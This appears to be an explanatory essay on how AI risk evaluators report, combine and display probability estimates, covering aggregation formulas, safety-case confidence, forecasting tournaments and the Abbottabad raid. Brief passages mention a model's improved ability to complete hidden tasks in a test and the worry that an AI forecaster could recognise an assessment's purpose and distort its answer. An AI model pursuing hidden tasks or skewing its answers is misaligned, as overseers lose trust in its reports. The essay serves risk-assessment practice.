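Disagreement made participants much more willing to wait when the analysts did not expect to learn more, but made no clear difference when they did. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible rule, but in the rescue scenario it led participants to favor an investigation that the analysts had just said would not help, even though the hostages might be moved in the meantime. An AI company's board might do the same if evaluators reported disagreement without explaining whether any available test could settle it.

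The second experiment tested whether people without training can produce such judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser paid 1,000 people online to answer 10 questions each from a list of 20, mostly about American politics and foreign affairs. Participants gave a probability for each question, then rated, on five-point scales, how much reliable information they had, whether reasonable people could differ, and whether further study could change their answer.

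Participants gave all three ratings the same value only 17% of the time, and in a quarter of cases the ratings differed by at least three points. These differences varied with the question, so they were not just noise. For example, when asked whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, participants thought they had unusually good information and were unusually unlikely to change their minds, but they also thought reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree.

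This is good evidence that people can tell the parts of confidence apart, but it doesn't show that they rate them correctly, because the researchers did not check whether estimates with high ratings turned out to be more accurate. The officials in the first experiment were also reacting to differences that the researchers had spelled out for them in a single sentence. Friedman and Zeckhauser knew of no real case in which national security officials had discussed all three parts together.

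### From "very low" to "low" in August 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had risen but was still called "very low". Anthropic also described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low on 24 July. Its August Risk Report raised the rating to "low".

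In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The company added that it believed its arguments likely still supported a lower rating.

Anthropic's two statements are consistent, because greater uncertainty can properly raise a very low estimate of risk. This differs from the mistake that the Bayesian objection warns against, which is giving a higher risk rating to express lower confidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has an argument that puts the risk at 0.1%, and had treated the argument as certain to be sound. After some surprising incidents, it sees a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 20%. Its new estimate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. That is eleven times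 the old estimate, even though the developer still thinks its argument is very probably right.

A reader cannot tell from "low" whether Anthropic concluded that catastrophe was more probable than it had thought, or kept the same best estimate and used a higher rating to warn that the estimate was uncertain. News coverage split in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* presented the change as a rise in risk, while The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributed it to uncertainty and not new evidence. The Next Web's description isn't quite right either, because the incidents were new evidence about how well the company understood its models.

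In the same Risk Report, Anthropic separated confidence from likelihood better when it assessed automated research. It rated the risk "low" and said separately that it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier reports. Its reasons included saturated tests and early signs of possible acceleration. Readers still don't know how probable "low" is, but they know why Anthropic's confidence fell.

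The misalignment rating also needed a statement of responsiveness. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that when Anthropic published the Risk Report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident involving Mythos 5 and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models. The transcripts were obtainable and could have moved the rating in either direction. A decision maker who knew this might have treated "low" as provisional and asked for another assessment after someone had read them.

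For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed its argument claim by claim. It reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing hidden tasks in one test, but not by enough to weaken the argument significantly. It also reported somewhat weaker evidence about the model's alignment than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less. The first finding is about likelihood and the second is about confidence, and Anthropic reported them separately. It could do the same in the headline rating. With the invented figures, the summary might read: "We estimate the risk at about 1%, up from 0.1%, because there is now a 5% chance that our main argument is wrong. Transcripts we have not yet read could change this estimate."

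### Confidence in a safety case

Safety engineers already have ways to state how much they trust an argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim, such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", into smaller claims until each one can be checked against evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put a number on the confidence a safety case deserves. They compare this to confidence in a forecast of sunshine from a forecaster whose sunny forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, where the 95% describes how reliable the forecasting is rather than the weather itself.

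An evaluator can be more confident in a weaker claim. In the earlier example, the evaluator with thin evidence can be only 62% confident that the safeguards fail less than 5% of the time, but 86% confident that they fail less than 10% of the time. A report should therefore always state the exact claim that each confidence level applies to.

Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, and 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Adding up the seven 0.7% doubts gives nearly the same answer. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would be only 70%. An argument with 50 such parts would need 99.9% confidence in each for 95% overall, and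 hardly anyone can justify that much confidence in a judgment about what attackers will do next year.

Relying on two independent arguments for the same conclusion would be less demanding. If each had an 80% chance of being sound, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was. Barrett and colleagues suggest looking for such structures, though arguments about the same model often aren't independent because they share assumptions.

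The final percentage is also easy to mistake for the chance of harm. A system may be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so a 5% doubt about the argument is not a 5% chance of harm. The decision maker also needs to know how large the risk would be if the argument failed, which was 20% in the misalignment example. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, recommend using its numbers only for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of a case. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

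Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the lowest-level probabilities with a Delphi exercise in which language models replace all the human experts. Other people could then rerun the exercise and read the reasoning behind each number, which they usually cannot do with a human panel. This would help an outside reviewer who suspects a developer of choosing convenient figures. But the exercise can give the same wrong answer every time it is run. Several copies of one model, or several models with similar training, may also share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds. Before relying on the method, a developer should score its estimates on claims already known to be true or false.

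The most useful part of the approach needs no probabilities. Assurance 2.0 requires the people who build a case to list its *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim, its evidence or an inference might be wrong. In the hypothetical fragment, the developer claims that it could take its AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, and cites a successful test of its emergency procedure. The defeater is that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure. A board can respond to this defeater, for instance by ordering an unannounced drill, but it can do little with a report that confidence is 93%.

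### Belief and plausibility

Some risk analysts think probability is the wrong tool when ignorance is the main problem. Lohn (2026) argues this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He describes a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

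Lohn writes such a judgment as a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: the weight of evidence for the event, the weight of evidence against it, and ignorance. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. To get a probability, he divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out.

The two evaluators who said 5% could use this to show how they differ. With invented weights, the one with little evidence might give [0.01, 0.19, 0.80] and the other [0.04, 0.76, 0.20]. Both triplets convert to a probability of 5%, but the first evaluator has a belief of 1% and a plausibility of 81%, while the second has 4% and 24%. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much each evaluator doesn't know, which readers couldn't tell from the 5% alone.

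Lohn suggests that some disputes about AI may be of this kind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics started with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and the concerned group with 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it and how much they thought they didn't know. But nobody asked them whether this was so, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different beliefs.

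The measures are difficult to calculate with because the resulting probability depends on how a triplet is converted. Another common conversion rule splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give the thin-evidence evaluator 41% and the other 14%, instead of 5% each. The decision maker would be choosing a rule without any evidence about which one was right, and that choice could determine whether the model is released.

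Combining experts' judgments makes this worse. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they mean certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. *Dempster's rule* removes the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in a catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance.

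| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

So the same two answers can produce a belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn admits that this variation is an important shortcoming. An event can also have high plausibility simply because there is a lack of evidence against it, so a decision maker who acted on plausibility alone would be most alarmed by risks nobody had studied.

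His practical advice still holds despite these problems. He recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, and also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Evaluators can answer in plain words, without triplets. The evaluator with thin evidence might say that one attempt in 20 got past the safeguards, that the other 19 failed, and that nobody has yet tried the methods a well-funded group would use.

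## Combining several estimates into one number

Even when evaluators report likelihood and confidence separately, a decision maker with a threshold usually wants one number to compare with it. The evaluators can talk until they agree on a number, or someone can apply a formula to their separate estimates. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues call these behavioural and mathematical aggregation. A formula is easier to check, and it leaves the original estimates intact. But the five estimates in the running example (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%) can combine to between 0.18% and 5.3%, depending on the formula.

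### The formulas

In the table, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the estimates of *n* evaluators. A probability *p* corresponds to odds *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so evaluator E's 20% is odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Odds convert back into a probability as *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*).

| Method | Formula | Result for the five evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 5.32% |
| Weighted mean | *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | 3.7% if E counts half as much as each of the others |
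| Trimmed mean | Mean of what remains after dropping the *k* lowest and *k* highest estimates | 2.2% with *k* = 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | *o* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), converted back to a probability | 1.4% |
| Median | Middle estimate when they are in order | 1% |
| Extremized geometric mean | *o* raised to a power *a* greater than 1, converted back to a probability | 0.18% with *a* = 1.5 |

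The five odds are 0.0010, 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.25. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.0146, which is a probability of 1.44%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer, so forecasters also call this method log-odds pooling. *Extremizing* means pushing a combined forecast away from 50%. Here, raising 0.0146 to the power 1.5 gives odds of 0.0018, or a probability of 0.18%, which is lower than four of the five evaluators' estimates.

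### Why the methods differ so much for rare events

Suppose the same five people forecast an election and answer 40%, 45%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 53%, and the median is 50%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

Rare events are different because estimates only a fraction of a percentage point apart can still differ by a large ratio. The mean depends on percentage points, so E's estimate dominates it, while A, B and C together contribute about a third of a percentage point. If A's estimate had been 100 times lower, at 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would have fallen only from 5.32% to 5.30%.

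The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so the same change would have cut it from 1.44% to 0.58%. Very low estimates can therefore pull it down sharply, just as high ones can pull up the mean. If one evaluator answers exactly 0%, the result is zero whatever the others answer.

Extremizing widens the gap further. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 lowers a 40% forecast to 35%, but it cuts a 1.44% forecast to about 0.18%, roughly an eighth as large.

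### When each method is justified

The mean is the right number if one evaluator's view of the world is correct and each evaluator is equally likely to be the one who holds it. The overall probability is then the sum of one-fifth of each evaluator's estimate. For a harm that would cost $10 billion, this gives an expected cost of $532 million, of which $400 million comes from the possibility that E is right. E's estimate still matters even if E is probably wrong. If E has only a 5% chance of being right and the other four share the rest equally, the combined probability is 2.6%.

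A median protects the panel against slips, such as E typing 20% instead of 2%. But it would still be 1% if D and E had both answered 90%, so a correct warning from a minority may not change it either. With a small and divided panel, the median also depends heavily on who takes part. Without C, it would have been halfway between 0.5% and 5%, or 2.75%.

Trimming is a compromise with the same weakness, since it always discards the most worried evaluator's estimate. It also works poorly for small panels, because a common choice is to trim 10% from each end, and 10% of five estimates is only half an estimate.

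The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the evaluators are all judging the same evidence and each is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If a new test result triples everyone's odds, it also triples their geometric mean, so the result is the same whether the estimates are updated before or after they are combined. With the arithmetic mean, updating the five estimates first gives 12.2%, while updating their mean gives 14.4%.

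*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two arguments for extremizing, which means moving the combined estimate away from 50%. The first is that the probability scale has ends. Someone who should say 1% can err downwards by at most one point but upwards by much more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. This affects the mean but not the median, and arguably not the mean of the log odds. The second argument applies to all three. Each forecaster knows only part of the group's evidence and is cautious as a result, but someone who knew all of it could be more certain.

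Suppose two evaluators start from a 10% chance that a safeguard fails. One finds a flaw that triples the odds, and the other finds a separate flaw that also triples them, so each now estimates 25%. A person who knew about both flaws would estimate 50%, but every kind of average gives 25%. If the two had found the same flaw, 25% would be correct.

This example also shows that extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction. Raising the odds of the pooled 25% to the power 1.5 gives 16%, which is further from the right answer. The evaluators started at 10%, so the correction has to move the forecast away from 10%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as a move directly away from a prior probability, the one people held before they saw their own evidence. In log odds, the extremized result is the prior plus *a* times the distance from the prior to the pooled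 forecast.

The prior makes an enormous difference for the five evaluators. With *a* = 1.5, their pooled 1.44% becomes:

- 0.18% if they started at 50%
- 0.76% if they started at 5%
- 5.3% if they started at 0.1%.

There is little reason to use the 0.18% figure, because it assumes a starting probability of 50% that a product causes a mass-casualty incident within a year, and nobody starts from that belief. The other two figures are only as reliable as a guess about what the evaluators initially believed.

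Extremizing also assumes that evaluators hold separate pieces of evidence, but evaluators of one AI model mostly read the same test results. Giving everyone the same evidence, which is good practice, removes much of the reason to extremize. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under a particular model of how information spreads, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve a pooled forecast than to worsen it when forecasters' information differs. The proof does not cover larger pushes or guarantee an improvement in any single case. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* also points out that the power is a free parameter. A developer that wants a lower number could get one by choosing a larger power.

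For a release decision, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is the best default if the evaluators disagree about how the world works, and the geometric mean of odds is better if they differ mainly through random error. The person collecting the estimates should choose the formula before seeing any of them.

Improving how estimates are collected can matter more than the choice of method for combining them. After the exchange of reasons described earlier, in which E corrected a misreading, the estimates were 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 4%. Their mean is 2.2%, their geometric mean of odds is 1.3% and their median is 1%. The highest of these results is about twice the lowest, whereas before the exchange it was five times the lowest.

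### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, whose forecasts were also used to test rounding, is the main source of evidence on which formulas work. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, when participants forecast 199 outcomes. The project randomly assigned most participants to work alone or in teams, with or without a short training course, and put the best 2% from the first year into elite teams. In the second year, forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question had average Brier scores of 0.195 for untrained people working alone, 0.14 for trained people in teams and 0.095 for the elite. These scores are for individual forecasts, not combined ones, and are half the size of those in the paper, which uses a different version of the Brier score.

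*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula for combining forecasts, using predictions of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 experts. The formula, which works on log odds and has one adjustable parameter, beat several widely used methods of combining forecasts.

The later paper *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) explains where such gains come from by separating systematic error, random error and the amount of real information in a forecast. For forecasts made 30 days before a question was settled, averaging the forecasts of untrained people improved the expected Brier score by 0.07 because random errors cancelled out. But the average was also too close to 50% and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02 and left a net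 gain of 0.05.

Heavy trimming and a *probit average* each removed most of the pull towards 50%. A probit average converts each probability into a position on the normal bell curve, averages the positions and converts the result back. Satopää and colleagues prefer it because nobody has a principled way to decide in advance how much to trim. For the five evaluators, the probit average is 1.8%.

They also tested a method designed to combine the different information each forecaster holds. With only five forecasters, it did as well as the probit average, and it improved as crowds of untrained people grew. But it did worse than the probit average when almost everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team. Teammates had already shared what they knew, so their remaining disagreement was mostly random error, which the method partly treated as information. Five employees who have read the same test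 reports resemble those teammates, which is another reason to avoid extremizing their estimates. For superforecasters, the differences between all these methods were small and not statistically significant.

Forecasters' past performance, when available, can improve a combined estimate. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compares polls of forecasters with prediction markets. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls, but team polls beat the markets after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the result for the group's usual bias.

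These results support combining estimates in general, but they don't show which formula to use for very low probabilities. Satopää and colleagues studied questions open for no more than 180 days and replaced every 0% forecast with 1%, which is ten times evaluator A's estimate. Their crowds usually had more than 50 members when they compared time horizons, and they could learn corrections from hundreds of outcomes. The choice of formula also has little effect on the Brier score at such low probabilities. If the true probability is 1.44%, reporting 5.32% adds only 0.0015 to the expected score, about a thirtieth of the net gain from averaging. A method could therefore win a tournament and still give a probability nearly four times too high or too low for a rare catastrophe.

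### Weighting evaluators by their records

A collector who knows that some evaluators are better forecasters can give them more weight. Satopää and colleagues based their weights on accuracy, defined as one minus a person's average Brier score, and on how often the person updated. These weights favor better forecasters only slightly. Someone with an average score of 0.10 has an accuracy of 0.9, and someone with 0.20 has an accuracy of 0.8, so the first gets at most 12.5% more weight for accuracy.

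Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a much harsher method called the classical model. Experts answer test questions about quantities in their field whose true values the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 95% chance of being below the high value.

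The organiser then calculates two scores for each expert. The calibration score *C* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those percentages by at least as much as this expert did. The information score *I* is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, and anyone whose *C* is below a chosen minimum gets no weight.

Suppose two evaluators answer ten test questions with equally narrow ranges. All ten true values fall inside the first evaluator's ranges, five above her middle values and five below. For the second evaluator, three true values fall below his ranges, two fall above, and five fall inside. Their calibration scores are about 0.55 and 0.014, so Cooke's method gives the first evaluator roughly 40 times as much weight. The method can therefore give one evaluator nearly all the weight, which is sensible only if the test questions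 resemble the real one.

Because catastrophes are too rare to provide a track record, whoever collects the estimates has to use proxy questions that can be answered within weeks or months. Examples include whether outside testers will get past the biology classifier in their first 40 hours, what share of 1,000 attempted attacks the safeguards will block, and whether a second laboratory will reproduce a worrying test result.

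Skill at these questions may not carry over to predicting the harm itself. Evaluator A multiplied three probabilities to get 0.1%: that a capable group tries to misuse the model, that it gets past the safeguards, and that the model's help makes the difference. Evaluators can quickly check estimates of the second with safeguard tests, and can partly check estimates of the third with trials that compare people working with and without AI. But no quick test can show who is good at estimating the first, which requires predicting the intentions of terrorist groups. It would be better to weight the evaluators separately for each probability than to let an excellent record in testing count toward all three.

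A useful track record also takes a long time to build. Suppose one evaluator's Brier score is better than another's by 0.03 on average, and the gap varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both evaluators would need to answer about 170 of the same questions before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap. With 20 questions, it is safer to give their estimates equal weight.

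The scoring rule also has to reward honest answers. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a Brier score weighted by participation rate rewards people for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. A developer can avoid this problem by having every evaluator answer the same questions on the same dates and applying an ordinary Brier or logarithmic score. The developer could also reward evaluators for predicting the median answer of a separate expert panel, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. But an evaluator who has found something the panel missed would then lose points for reporting it.

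### Risk models that combine estimates step by step

Some researchers ask experts about each step that leads to a catastrophe, instead of asking for the probability of the catastrophe itself. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published one of the most detailed attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

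Each model estimates yearly damage as the number of attackers, times the number of attempts each one makes, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a successful attempt. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of steps such as gaining access and running malicious code. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one has succeeded.

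For one model, in which criminals hold the data of small and medium-sized firms to ransom, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular test problem but nothing harder. With ten factors and five test problems, each expert made up to 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value was in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters and privately made a second round of estimates.

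The researchers combined the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*, calculating the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Because every expert is equally likely to be picked, the average over all runs is the arithmetic mean of the experts' separate results.

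The combined estimate can change if the analyst doesn't draw all the factors from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each, and another gives both 50%. Multiplying each expert's own estimates gives 1% and 25%, with a mean of 13%. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 30% × 30%, or 9%. Experts who think AI helps attackers with one step often think it helps with the others, and averaging step by step ignores this correlation.

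Murray and colleagues report the middle half of the simulated results as their main interval. In the human experts' model, the mean increase in risk was above this interval, so more than three-quarters of the simulated results were lower than the mean. A few very large results pulled it up. This is the same gap between mean and median as in the five-evaluator case, and a reader who saw only the mean would not know about it.

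The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some of their answers also look like mistakes. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its level without AI, apparently after overlooking that level, and another gave the same answer for every test problem. To check the experts who review the models, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

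Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their method probably underestimates the risk from rare, very costly attacks, because experts gave ranges for average damage, not for the worst cases. It also leaves out some connections between factors, such as easier attacks attracting more attackers.

Such connections can change a result greatly. An attack with three independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, succeeds one time in 1,000, but if the same AI ability unlocks all three steps, the attack succeeds one time in ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a meeting where 22 experts discussed these methods, points out that most current models assume independence although AI abilities tend to rise together. It also points out that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs to check.

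The same difficulty arises when combining estimates of different risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they could only occur together, the chance would be 10%. The separate estimates aren't enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

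Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. If the models agree, the estimate deserves more confidence, and if they disagree, the analyst learns which assumptions matter most. They also warn that any set of scenarios is incomplete, so the total may work better as a lower limit on the risk. A decision maker who wants to know whether the risk is safely below a threshold needs an upper limit.

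### Adding AI forecasters to the pool

Human experts are scarce and slow, so Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to make the estimates for their other eight scenarios. It answered as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the one scenario that human experts had also assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large using the human experts' estimates as using the model's.

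The five invented experts also agreed with one another more than the real ones did, and their ranges were too narrow in places. In two scenarios, the results implied that current AI made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues say this happened partly because the AI predicted that current tools would hinder attackers, and partly because it replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the average.

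Different AI models also tend to agree with one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to a question on which human experts disagree widely. The mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. More expensive models gave higher estimates. Newer models agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points compared with 5.5 for older ones. These models learned from overlapping text and had similar training, so their errors are probably similar.

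If *n* forecasts have equally large errors and every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging forecasts from 241 models reduces random error about as much as averaging two independent forecasts.

Studies of AI forecasting teams agree that variety helps. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested combinations of models on 113 yes-or-no questions and found that the best teams combined forecasters that were accurate and made different mistakes. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can improve a team more than a stronger one that duplicates the others, and giving each AI different evidence reduces herding. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) uses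 weights learned from each model's past forecasts in both a weighted mean and weighted log-odds pooling.

Combining human and AI judgments does not always improve a forecast. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reports that independent human and AI judgments seem to combine well only when they are uncorrelated. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, in which the best AI model alone beat both its combination with the best human and the average of all 20 AI models. But the researchers identified the best forecaster only afterwards. A developer choosing a panel in advance doesn't know which forecaster will do best, and a sensible mixture protects it against picking the wrong one.

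Using AI forecasters to estimate AI risk also raises a problem that Jackson and colleagues call circularity, in which the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. A capable model might recognise the purpose of the question and distort its answer. Using a model from a different developer helps a little, and scoring the model on the same proxy questions as the human evaluators helps more.

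The collector also has to decide how to count repeated runs of one AI model. Suppose someone adds 20 runs, each giving 1%, to the five evaluators' estimates. The mean falls from 5.3% to 1.9%, just below the 2% threshold, although the panel has gained at most one new opinion. If the collector averages the 20 runs first and counts them as a sixth evaluator, the mean is 4.6%.

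## Showing the spread and recording dissent

Evaluators can put the disagreement that a combined number hides back on the page in several ways, and each one leaves something out.

### Five ways to show one disagreement

| Format | Wording for the five evaluators | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Range | "Estimates run from 0.1% to 20%." | Where most evaluators stand |
| Quantiles | "The median is 1%, and the middle half of estimates runs from 0.5% to 5%." | The estimates of A and E |
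| Dots | Five marks on a line, with the 2% threshold drawn in | Who gave each estimate, and why |
| Camps | "Three evaluators trust the safeguards and say 1% or less. Two don't, and say 5% or more." | Differences within each camp |
| Dissenting note | "The panel puts the risk at about 1%. Evaluator E puts it at 20%, because ..." | Whether anyone else partly agrees with E |

A range is the most compact format and the least informative. Five evaluators would produce a range of "0.1% to 20%" whether four said 20% and one said 0.1%, for a mean of 16%, or four said 0.1% and one said 20%, for a mean of 4.1%. An extra evaluator can widen a range but never narrow it, so a developer that consults 50 people will probably report a wider range than one that consults five, even if the 50 agree more closely.

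Quantiles fix this for panels of dozens. With five people, the quartiles and median are just the answers of B, C and D, so E could move from 20% to 90% without changing them. Readers may also mistake quantiles for a margin of error. If five evaluators each said "1%, but it could be anything from 0.01% to 10%", the middle half of their estimates would run from 1% to 1%, which looks like certainty. The report has to state whether an interval shows disagreement between evaluators or each evaluator's own uncertainty.

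Dots show clusters and outliers at a glance, but their appearance depends on the axis. On an ordinary axis from 0% to 20%, A, B and C are bunched in the first twentieth of the line. A logarithmic axis, which gives every factor of ten the same length, separates them but makes E look less unusual. It also makes the gap between A and B (a factor of five, but only 0.4 percentage points) look wider than the gap between D and E (a factor of four, but 15 percentage points). Printing the number beside each dot helps.

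Reporting camps helps the reader see why people disagree, which numbers alone can't show. But the report's writer may invent the camps. For example, the writer might group D (5%) with E (20%) only because both are above the threshold, even though D is much closer to C (1%) in percentage points. Camps are worth reporting when the members of each one share a reason for their estimates, such as distrust of the same safeguard.

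A dissenting note gives the most space to a minority's reasons, but it makes everyone else appear to agree. D would also hold the model back, but a reader of E's note wouldn't know that unless D wrote one too.

A report from five evaluators can list each person's estimate, evidence and main reason in a table that takes up less than half a page. Deciding what to include is harder with a large panel, or in a one-paragraph summary for executives.

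### The compound in Abbottabad

In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to send a team into a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reconstructs the debate from journalists' accounts. The CIA had found the compound by following a man it believed had once been bin Laden's courier. The man had told someone on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". This suggested he was working for al-Qaeda again, but much of the evidence also fitted some other rich recluse, such as a drug dealer.

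The question came up in about 40 intelligence reviews. At a meeting in March, Obama's advisers gave him their probabilities that bin Laden was there:

- The leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%.
- Most people were at about 80%.
- Michael Morell, by then the CIA's deputy director, said 60%.
- A "red team", whose job was to attack the evidence, said 40%, or 30% in some accounts.

Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that they differed because of their past experience, which in his case included the mistaken judgments about Iraqi weapons. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty. A week after the raid, he called it "a 55-45 situation" on television, in a clip that NPR's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* replayed.

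The plain average of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%. An average of 50% would require giving the red team's 40% about three-quarters of the weight and dividing the rest equally among the others. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the red team's estimate deserved less weight than the others, because the red team was told to be sceptical. They suggest two explanations for Obama's 50%: people shade probabilities towards caution when the evidence is ambiguous, and they fall back on "fifty-fifty" when a question seems too complicated.

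Obama may also have had a better reason. His advisers had all studied the same evidence, so they could all be wrong together, as their predecessors had been about Iraq. Averaging their estimates doesn't account for that. He approved the raid, and bin Laden was there. The 19-point difference would have mattered only if Obama had required odds between 50% and 69% before acting. A president who heard the same advisers and also settled on 50%, but required 60%, would have called off the raid.

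### Whether a range adds anything

Friedman and Zeckhauser use the case to argue that a range of probabilities is no different from a single number for someone choosing between actions now. Suppose a person wins a prize by drawing a red marble from one of two identical-looking urns. In one urn 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other 80% are. The chance of winning is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%. Anyone who bet as if it were 50% would be treating the 40% urn as more likely for no reason. If the 80% figure were twice as credible as the 40% figure, the chance of winning would be 67%.

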